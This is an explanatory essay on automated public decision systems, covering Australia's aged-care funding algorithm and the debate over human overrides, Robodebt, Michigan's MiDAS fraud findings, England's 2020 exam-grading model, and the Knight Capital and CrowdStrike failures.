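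The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, but the third layer consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight. For Support at Home, the algorithm assigns the person one of eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm rates how urgently the person needs the money, which affects their place in the queue.

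The algorithm always gives identical answers the same level, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person. Dividing people into levels can then magnify a small difference. In an invented example, level 5 starts at 60 points, a woman's correct score is 59, and assessors' scores scatter around the correct one with a standard deviation of 2. About 31 per cent of assessors would wrongly put her in level 5. Hindustan Times puts the cost of being one level out at between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The algorithm therefore removes only the noise that used to enter after the interview. The validated instruments should reduce the noise in the interview itself, but the department could measure by how much only if it had people assessed twice.

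Assessors can also type notes, and those in the trials said they valued this. The algorithm doesn't use the notes. Julia Atkinson, another official at the hearing, said they help assessors write a support plan once they know the funding level. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or priority. Both had a point. A good plan helps people use their funding well, but an unusual fact, such as the flat that Anna Berg's brother kept in another town, would affect only how they spend the money, not how much they get.

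### What the department tested beforehand

The department started a three-month live trial in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding, and it thought such a period prudent before full use. It did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, which was "out of scope". Taylor Fry understood that substantial testing would come first and would inform how much final responsibility a person kept.

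Some scales and tests produced little data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, probably because the rest did not meet the criteria for using them. That is fewer than about 660 people per scale, or roughly 80 per funding level if they were spread evenly across the eight levels. Few assessors used the cognitive tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

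More data of the same kind could not have shown whether a level was right. Hindustan Times explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and check whether the services they receive produce good outcomes. The designers instead had experts estimate from the answers how much support someone would need. Any bias those experts shared is now part of the formula. The article found no public evidence that anybody had compared the results with outcomes, and warned that the algorithm might be giving people systematically less support than experts would.

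The department has also said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm. Those records can show how often particular needs occur together, but they cannot show that a person at level 3 needed level 4 unless somebody recorded how that person managed afterwards.

In the 2022 trial with actors, assessors could still override the result. The officials at the hearing said the government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised an override, and that officials conceded at a Senate estimates hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department had tested a questionnaire on thousands of people, but that did not test an algorithm whose result assessors could not change.

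### What assessors can still change

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department prepared to issue a revised manual to assessors. Under it, anyone recommending ongoing home support would have to accept the tool's result and could not, for example, move a person from level 3 to level 4. The department's legal reason was that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow approval of a different one. In its prepared answers, the department also ruled out overrides for First Nations people and said assessors should use culturally appropriate instruments for them where they could.

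Assessors could still override the result to recommend short-term help, such as restorative, transition or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care without ongoing home support. The software therefore kept its override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to take a "supportive and educational approach" with organisations that did not follow the guidance. Australian assessors lack the authority to change a person's level, even when they have just spent three hours with that person, whereas the Dutch student-grant officers could reject a result but did not.

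Assessors now influence the outcome mostly through how they record the facts. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. According to Atkinson, the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool as trained. If the delegate finds an error, she has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction. This allows wrong answers to be fixed, but it doesn't help when all the answers are right and the level still looks too low.

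An assessor in that position may be tempted to adjust the answers until the level fits, as some US child-welfare caseworkers did to obtain higher foster-care payments. Nobody knows how often this happens in Australia. If it does, the file will look consistent and the department will not learn about the fault that prompted the change. Officials could not tell the committee how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. Allowing overrides with a written reason would at least have given them a list of cases in which a trained person who had met the client thought the result was wrong.

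The government decides whether to change the algorithm for everybody, and it has been slow to act. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch, it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. At the previous year's rate of about 200,000 assessments, assessors would have completed about 117,000 in those seven months, so a fault affecting one person in a hundred would have reached nearly 1,200 people. The new pathway also covers only one diagnosis. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman later described a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint cannot show how common such waits are, but it illustrates why a power to correct the result months later may be of little use to someone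 who is deteriorating quickly.

### Why the review figures are not an error rate

People who disagree with their level can ask the department to review the decision within 28 days of receiving it. Pugh gave the committee the first set of figures below, and Liao reports the second.

| Reviews since 1 November 2025 | At the hearing of 1 April 2026 | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | about 800 | 989 |
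| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | not given | 102 |

The June outcomes add up to 541, so 65 finalised requests have no stated outcome. Reviewers had changed the decision in 13 per cent of finalised cases by April and 22 per cent by June. Among the cases in which they either affirmed or changed the decision, the June figure is 59 per cent. None of these percentages is the share of older people who got the wrong level.

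The people who ask for a review are not typical of everyone assessed. Those who received too much seldom complain, and some who received too little may be too ill to ask or may not know how the algorithm reached its result. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed had asked for a review by June. The true error rate could therefore be almost anywhere between about 0.1 per cent, if everyone who didn't ask had the right level, and 59 per cent, if they had the wrong level as often as the people whose cases reviewers affirmed or changed.

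A change on review does not necessarily mean the algorithm was at fault either, because the assessor may have entered something incorrectly. Pugh's figures covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, which may include some that the algorithm did not make. If a reviewer must apply the same rules as the delegate, she will affirm a level that the algorithm calculated correctly from correct answers, even if a clinician would consider it far too low.

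The rise in requests is more informative. There were 170 in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Publicity and a new law probably explain some of the increase. But assessors used to be able to settle a disagreement by changing the level themselves, and many of these disagreements now likely go to the department.

To estimate the error rate, the department could draw a random sample of completed assessments and have two experienced clinicians reassess each person without seeing the algorithm's level. The differences between the clinicians would show how much their judgements vary, and their average difference from the algorithm would show whether it sets levels too low or too high by their standards. The study would take staff away from other work at a bad time, since the Australian National Audit Office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in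 October 2025, for 53.5 days on average. However, a sample of 1,000 would be small compared with that queue.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026 concluding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) makes clear that his office did not examine whether the levels were clinically right and has no figure for how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that many outcomes were inappropriate, but this is not a measured failure rate. His findings are stronger on how the department designed, explained and supervised the system.

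He found that the trials and consultations the department cited had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also wrote that the department, which had justified the ban on overrides by citing the law's requirements, "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework.

Anderson said that unless the department made the tool more transparent, it was a "technological black box". In October 2025, a department official had written in an email that it was not a black box, and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because someone with access to the regression equations can work out exactly why a person got level 3, but the Rules set out only the first two layers and omit the equations. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch.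 The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, let people seek a review, and publish the rules and algorithms they use. It also wanted a body to oversee and audit such decisions.

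Supervision of the assessors was weak too. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian story, reports that the department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts or verified that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. These lapses matter more in a system where the only human judgement is in the assessor's answers. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults. By the Ombudsman's account, then, the department had removed the assessors' power to correct a bad result without making sure that their answers were sound or that it would notice bad results itself.

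His ten recommendations included changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

### The government's reply and the campaign for an override

The department "noted" that recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. According to Liao, an assessor using that process may change the answers she has entered, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. UA.News dates the announcement of a new review procedure to July, while SocialMag dates it to 16 October. Anderson doubted that referring mistaken decisions to the department would be enough.

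In March, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the tool was working well. But after the Ombudsman's report, he and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the assessment system was not always producing the right result. They have commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and expect to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

A bill from Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, would go further by letting qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they thought the result was wrong. In June, HelloCare (2026) reported that the bill's passage depended on the crossbench, the senators outside the two main party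 blocs. Campaigners later claimed, in the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, that the Senate had passed the bill and the government was blocking it in the House of Representatives.

The Senate committee agreed in an interim report in November 2026. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), and HeadTopics adds that the committee wants the law changed immediately so that they can do so at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate need. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had also listed flaws in the tool among the reasons the programme was falling short of its aims. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their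 position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

The department's concern about cost would remain even if the bill became law. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of support at the end of June 2026. The average step between levels is about A$9,600 a year, so under a fixed budget, moving 100 people up one level would use the money for about 90 lowest-level packages. But money was not the only limit. According to HeadTopics, MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed a shortage of capacity among providers.

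An override would also not have to bring back all the old variation. Under the old system, the department could see that one jurisdiction approved far more top-level packages than another, but not whether its residents were frailer. The algorithm now assigns every person a level, which gives the department a common baseline. If assessors could override that level but had to give reasons, the department could see which organisations did so most often, in which direction and for what kinds of client. It could also have a second clinician check a sample of the reasons.

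## Official inquiries into automated debts, fraud findings and exam grades

Nobody has measured how often Australia's aged-care tool sets the wrong funding level. More is known about three earlier systems that governments had to stop. Australia used Robodebt to raise welfare debts from 2015 to 2019, Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015, and England used a statistical model to set exam grades in August 2020. Court judgments, inquiries and official reviews give a rough idea of how many people each system affected, who had warned about it and how long it took to stop.

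### A year's income divided by 26

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures cover longer periods. Under Robodebt, a computer spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. When Justice Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, he described what happened next. If the averaged income suggested an overpayment, the person received a letter telling her to confirm or update her income by a deadline. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the system treated the averaged amount as her actual earnings and sent her a debt notice. The government could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account.

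Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. If her tax record shows the whole year as one period of employment, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of its 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She is entitled to the full A$600, but someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$175. The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

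Her case is extreme, but the method goes wrong whenever earnings vary, because at least one fortnight is then below the average and an honest report for it looks too low. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes Professor Whiteford's analysis of government data, which found that almost nobody who received income while Robodebt was running had completely stable earnings, and that many people were on benefits for only part of a year.

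Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had used averaging before, but relatively rarely and usually by agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Under Robodebt, Centrelink no longer had to establish what a person had earned in a given fortnight before claiming a debt. Recipients instead had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. An official could have quickly learned when the woman's job ended by calling her former employer.

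The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts were invalid because averaging alone could not prove them. However, when officials recalculated some of the debts from proper records, they found that some recipients had owed at least as much as the government had taken.

### Five years of warnings

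In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, gave the first warning that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the department thought new legislation was necessary. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and included a claim that the way income was assessed would not change.

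In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal.

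Recipients who sought a review often won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the government went on averaging everyone else's income. It also did not appeal, although an appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency tell senior officers about significant tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

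By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements, which shows that it had the power to stop the program. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The Ombudsman had depended on the department's account, and his conclusion helped to keep the scheme running. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The commission made its findings against Wilson and Withnell on the balance of probabilities, and thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence by either.

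The scheme ended in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That month recipients began a class action, and the government conceded a test case brought by a woman named Amato. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had been apparent by the beginning of 2017. If the debts had been spread evenly over the scheme's 52 months, about 280,000 of the 433,000 people would have received theirs after that point. The real pace varied, so this is only a rough estimate of how many people the delay affected.

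### What Australia repaid

The government began refunding the money in July 2020. It had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. The additional A$112 million came to roughly A$280 each for about 394,000 people, before legal costs.

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and suspected a massive blunder. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. Based on these, two recipients moved to reopen the case and accuse officials of misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly misusing their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim.

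Most recipients can choose either an individual assessment or a fixed payment, which is A$1,000 or A$1,750 depending on whether the government took money they did not owe. The last assessed payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began. Some of the compensation is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

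The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, so the figure appears to include debts the government had no valid claim to. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion if the government pays the full amount. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

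### Fraud findings without a caseworker

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims in October 2013. MiDAS could treat a difference between two records as fraud, not just as a debt, as Robodebt did. Suppose a laid-off mechanic truthfully reports no earnings for a week, but his former employer's records put his last wages in that week. A caseworker could ask both of them about the discrepancy, and she would have to consider whether the mechanic had meant to deceive the agency before accusing him of fraud. MiDAS issued the finding without anyone asking either of them. According to Bridge Michigan, the state had designed the system to work without human oversight.

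The data were also incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data into the US$47 million system. MiDAS therefore often issued accusations without all the information it needed. If a document failed to load, the claimant could appear to have hidden it.

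An appeal could have corrected such a mistake only if the claimant knew about the accusation in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency did not give accused claimants adequate or proper notice, which prevented them from appealing before the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

After about 22 months of unsupervised fraud findings, Michigan changed its policy in 2015 so that employees had to review and issue all of them. According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, the agency also re-examined old cases after federal officials, including Congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns.

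### Which cases the 93 per cent covers

The most commonly quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from the first of several reviews, each of which covered a different set of cases.

| Cases examined | Number | Share in which the fraud finding failed |
|---|---|---|
| First state review, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Later review of findings from 2013–15, results by May 2017 | part of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
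| All reviewed cases without an appeal, August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 70% |
| Appeals, according to the state auditor in February 2016 | not given | 92% |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind the first row. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or about 93 per cent. Applying that rate to all the flagged cases would give about 50,000 false accusations, but later results suggest that this is too high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had confirmed slightly more than half of the findings it had re-examined that year.

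*Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (WKAR, 2017) gives the final count. The agency reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. If the 62,000 cases include the first 22,427, it reversed roughly 58 per cent of the others. The auditor's figure covers only appeals, which are as poor a guide to the overall error rate as the aged-care reviews. The agency had a reason to be lenient with itself because it was re-examining its own findings, but even its own count shows that most of the accusations were wrong.

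Michigan paid back less than Australia did. In early 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled one lawsuit over fraud findings made by computer. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), it promised clearer forms and said it would continue to delay collecting money while a claimant's appeal was pending. By August it was refunding US$20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

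These counts may leave out some people. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports on a separate lawsuit, filed in 2015, in which a lawyer for the state disclosed that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims going back another six years. The agency kept the software long after it stopped the unsupervised findings. It eventually awarded Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS and expected to have the new system running in two years.

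### Grades from a school's past results

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. It asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to those of other years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had teachers estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and rank the students. Schools submitted more than five million of these grades and rankings.

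The teachers' grades were too high to match earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calculates that the share of A-levels at the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. They knew that some students have a bad day every year but could hardly predict which ones, so their grades were too high overall even when each looked reasonable. Some teachers were also more generous than others, so a student with a cautious teacher could lose a university place to an equally able student at another school with an optimistic one. Ofqual gave fairness between schools as its main reason for standardising.

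It tested several statistical models on earlier years' results and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting particular groups. For each school and subject, the model used the school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, to predict how many students would get each grade. The teachers' ranking of students then determined who got each grade.

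In an invented class of 20, the teacher proposes five As, eight Bs, six Cs and one D. Based on past results, the class would get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The top two students keep their As, but the next three drop to a B even if their work is as good as that of earlier students who got an A. In total, 11 of the 20 students drop a grade. The teacher's knowledge of each student affects that student's rank but cannot raise the number of good grades available to the class. A school with a poor record and one exceptional year would suffer most, unless earlier exams had already shown that this year's students were stronger.

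Percentages based on a few students are unreliable, since one person in a class of five is 20 per cent of the results. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current entry and the past data, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Ofqual said no statistical model could predict reliably for such small groups. But because teachers had been optimistic, students in small classes were more likely to keep a generous grade. Ofqual acknowledged that this made results in some subjects much higher.

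Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of final grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. In the invented class the figure would be 100 per cent, although more than half the students had lost a grade. In tests on 2019 data, which left out schools with very few entries, the model came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. A student who thought her grade was too low could sit an exam in the autumn, but her university course might have started by then.

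Ofqual published its account of the model on 13 August, the day A-level students received their results. The government abandoned the model four days later (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The reversal lowered no student's grade, but it brought back the problem Ofqual had tried to solve. Since everyone got at least the teacher's grade, at least 13.9 per cent of A-level grades had to be A*. The differences between cautious and optimistic schools also returned.

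### Four days or four years

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Exam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system standardised | Earnings, spread evenly over fortnights | When a mismatch in the records counted as fraud | The number of students at each grade in a school |
| Human check removed | Finding evidence of fortnightly income before claiming a debt | A caseworker's decision | The teacher's choice of grade |
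| Scale | about 433,000 people | 53,633 flagged cases | more than 5 million teacher grades and rankings |
| Time from first use to stopping | 4 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months | 4 days |
| Start of refunds or correction | 8 months after stopping | by 2 years after stopping | with the decision to stop |

Three systems are too few to prove why one stopped so much sooner, but the differences suggest some reasons. The exam results were easy to check because teachers knew which grades they had submitted, so a school could see within hours how many the model had lowered. A Robodebt recipient saw only her own letter, which might concern wages from several years before, and she could easily believe she had made a mistake. In Michigan, some of the accused did not receive proper notice.

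Everyone taking A-levels also got their results on the same day. Students could compare grades at once, and with university places at stake they had an urgent reason to complain together. Robodebt letters and fraud findings went out over months and years, so each complaint could look like an isolated case. The timing also limited what stopping the exam model quickly could achieve. In the earlier calculation of a shared failure, each day's delay adds more cases, but the exam model had produced all its A-level grades on the first day. Stopping it could only shorten the harm and spare the younger students still waiting for their GCSE results.

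The standing of the people affected probably also mattered. Nobody had accused the exam students of anything, and they had parents and schools to speak for them. Murphy noted that many people on income support are vulnerable or poorly equipped to challenge a debt, and that those who objected to the 2021 settlement often described their shame at being branded welfare cheats. Ministers had encouraged the suspicion of cheating by talking about benefit fraud and honest mistakes together. As Beach recounts, the Royal Commission found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had used the media in a way that discouraged criticism of the scheme.

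The exam model was also easier to abandon than Robodebt. The teachers' grades were already on file, so officials could replace five months' work by giving each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. To replace Robodebt, the government would have had to investigate each debt properly or give up the money it had counted on saving. Because mistaken debts brought in money, the department also had less reason to look for errors.

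### Systems that no one investigates

Inquiries are better at showing how a failure happened than how common such failures are. Even their account of how it happened depends on whether investigators can demand documents. Murphy and Beach reached different views of what Australian officials might have known, largely because a royal commission published thousands of documents between their two accounts. The fullest explanation of the English grading model comes from Ofqual, which wrote it before the reversal and defended its own work.

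Governments also don't hold inquiries into systems that work correctly, so inquiries offer little to compare the failures with. Suppose a country has 200 automated systems and ten fail badly. Investigators find that eight of the ten had no member of staff checking the results, and conclude that removing the check caused the failures. Whether the evidence supports that conclusion depends on the 190 successful systems, which they didn't examine. If 152 of those had no check either, the failure rate was 5 per cent with or without one. If only 38 had no check, the failure rate was about 17 per cent without one and just over 1 per cent with one.

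The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted an auditing body, which could provide the missing comparison if it examined a random sample of systems as well as those that had attracted complaints.

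## Incident reports from trading, software updates and driverless cars

England took four days to abandon its exam model, but a faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, and a faulty software update can disable millions of computers in less than two hours. At that speed, a right to object afterwards does little to limit the harm, so either the system must stop itself or somebody must stop it at once. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from reports on single incidents by regulators or the companies responsible.

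### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

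The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

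In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. No second person checked the work.

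At 8:01 on the morning the programme began, Knight's systems started sending staff automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening, but its account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well.

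By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Staff saw the problem almost immediately, so nearly all the delay was in stopping it. Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to diagnose the fault first. Diagnosing first is sensible when a fault does little harm in the meantime, but this one cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute.

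### Limits that act before a person can

Trading is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so regulators rely on a fixed procedure to intervene. An SEC rule in force since 2011 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, that duplicate other orders, or that have an abnormal price or size. A check comparing the shares SMARS was ordering with the shares customers had requested would have caught the fault on the first order.

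Knight had a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The program built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, it would have passed the limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. It relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

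Automatic limits can block legitimate trading. If Knight had set a limit of $100 million that cut off trading, SMARS would have reached it in about 40 seconds at the average pace, and Knight would have lost about $7 million, assuming losses in the same proportion to positions. But a broker of Knight's size might also reach $100 million on a busy day without any fault, and its customers would have to wait while somebody checked. A higher limit would interrupt them less often but let a real fault run longer. Whoever sets the limit uses discretion in advance, much like the designer who decided what "household" would mean.

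The rule had been in force for a year but did not protect Knight. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3 per cent of its losses from the SMARS malfunction.

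Stock exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. At 20 per cent the market closes until the next day. The exchanges used the 15-minute pause four times in March 2020. The halts give people time to find out what is happening, which Bainbridge's plant operators lacked.

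Market-wide halts would be little use against a fault like Knight's. The faulty system mostly bought some stocks and mostly sold others, so its effects on an index would partly cancel out. Halts can also make a fall worse if investors rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. The mechanism closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended its use.

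### One file on eight million machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where it can watch for attacks. The company regularly sends this software small files that describe what to look for. One file, released on 19 July 2024, made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

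The cause, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, was that one part of the system expected 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so testing did not reveal that it was missing. The July file made the software look for an actual value there. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the software then read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed the core of Windows.

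CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had been switched off, but many that had already received the file crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Somebody often had to go to the machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Although one company had distributed the fault, the repair depended on how many technicians its customers employed. If each repair took 15 minutes on average, 8 million machines would need 2 million hours of work, or about 1,000 people working full-time for a year.

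Many machines were working again within hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows machines online was about 99 per cent of the number before the update, and that it normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Both counts include machines that never crashed. If the 8 million affected machines were a quarter of the total, and the 1 per cent shortfall was not just normal variation, 320,000 machines would still have been offline, or 4 per cent of those affected.

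A staged release limits how many machines a bad file can reach. Suppose a company sends each file to 1 per cent of 8 million machines, waits three hours and then sends it to the rest. A file that crashes every machine would disable 80,000 of them and spare 7.92 million. But with every file, most customers would go three more hours without protection against the threat it describes. If attackers break into 200 unprotected machines an hour, and the company releases 500 good files for each disastrous one, the delays would allow 300,000 break-ins for every 7.92 million crashes they prevent. If a break-in is no worse than a crash, attackers would have to break into about 5,300 machines an hour before the delays did more harm than good. A break-in might be much worse than a crash when a file is urgent, and the company could shorten the wait for such files.

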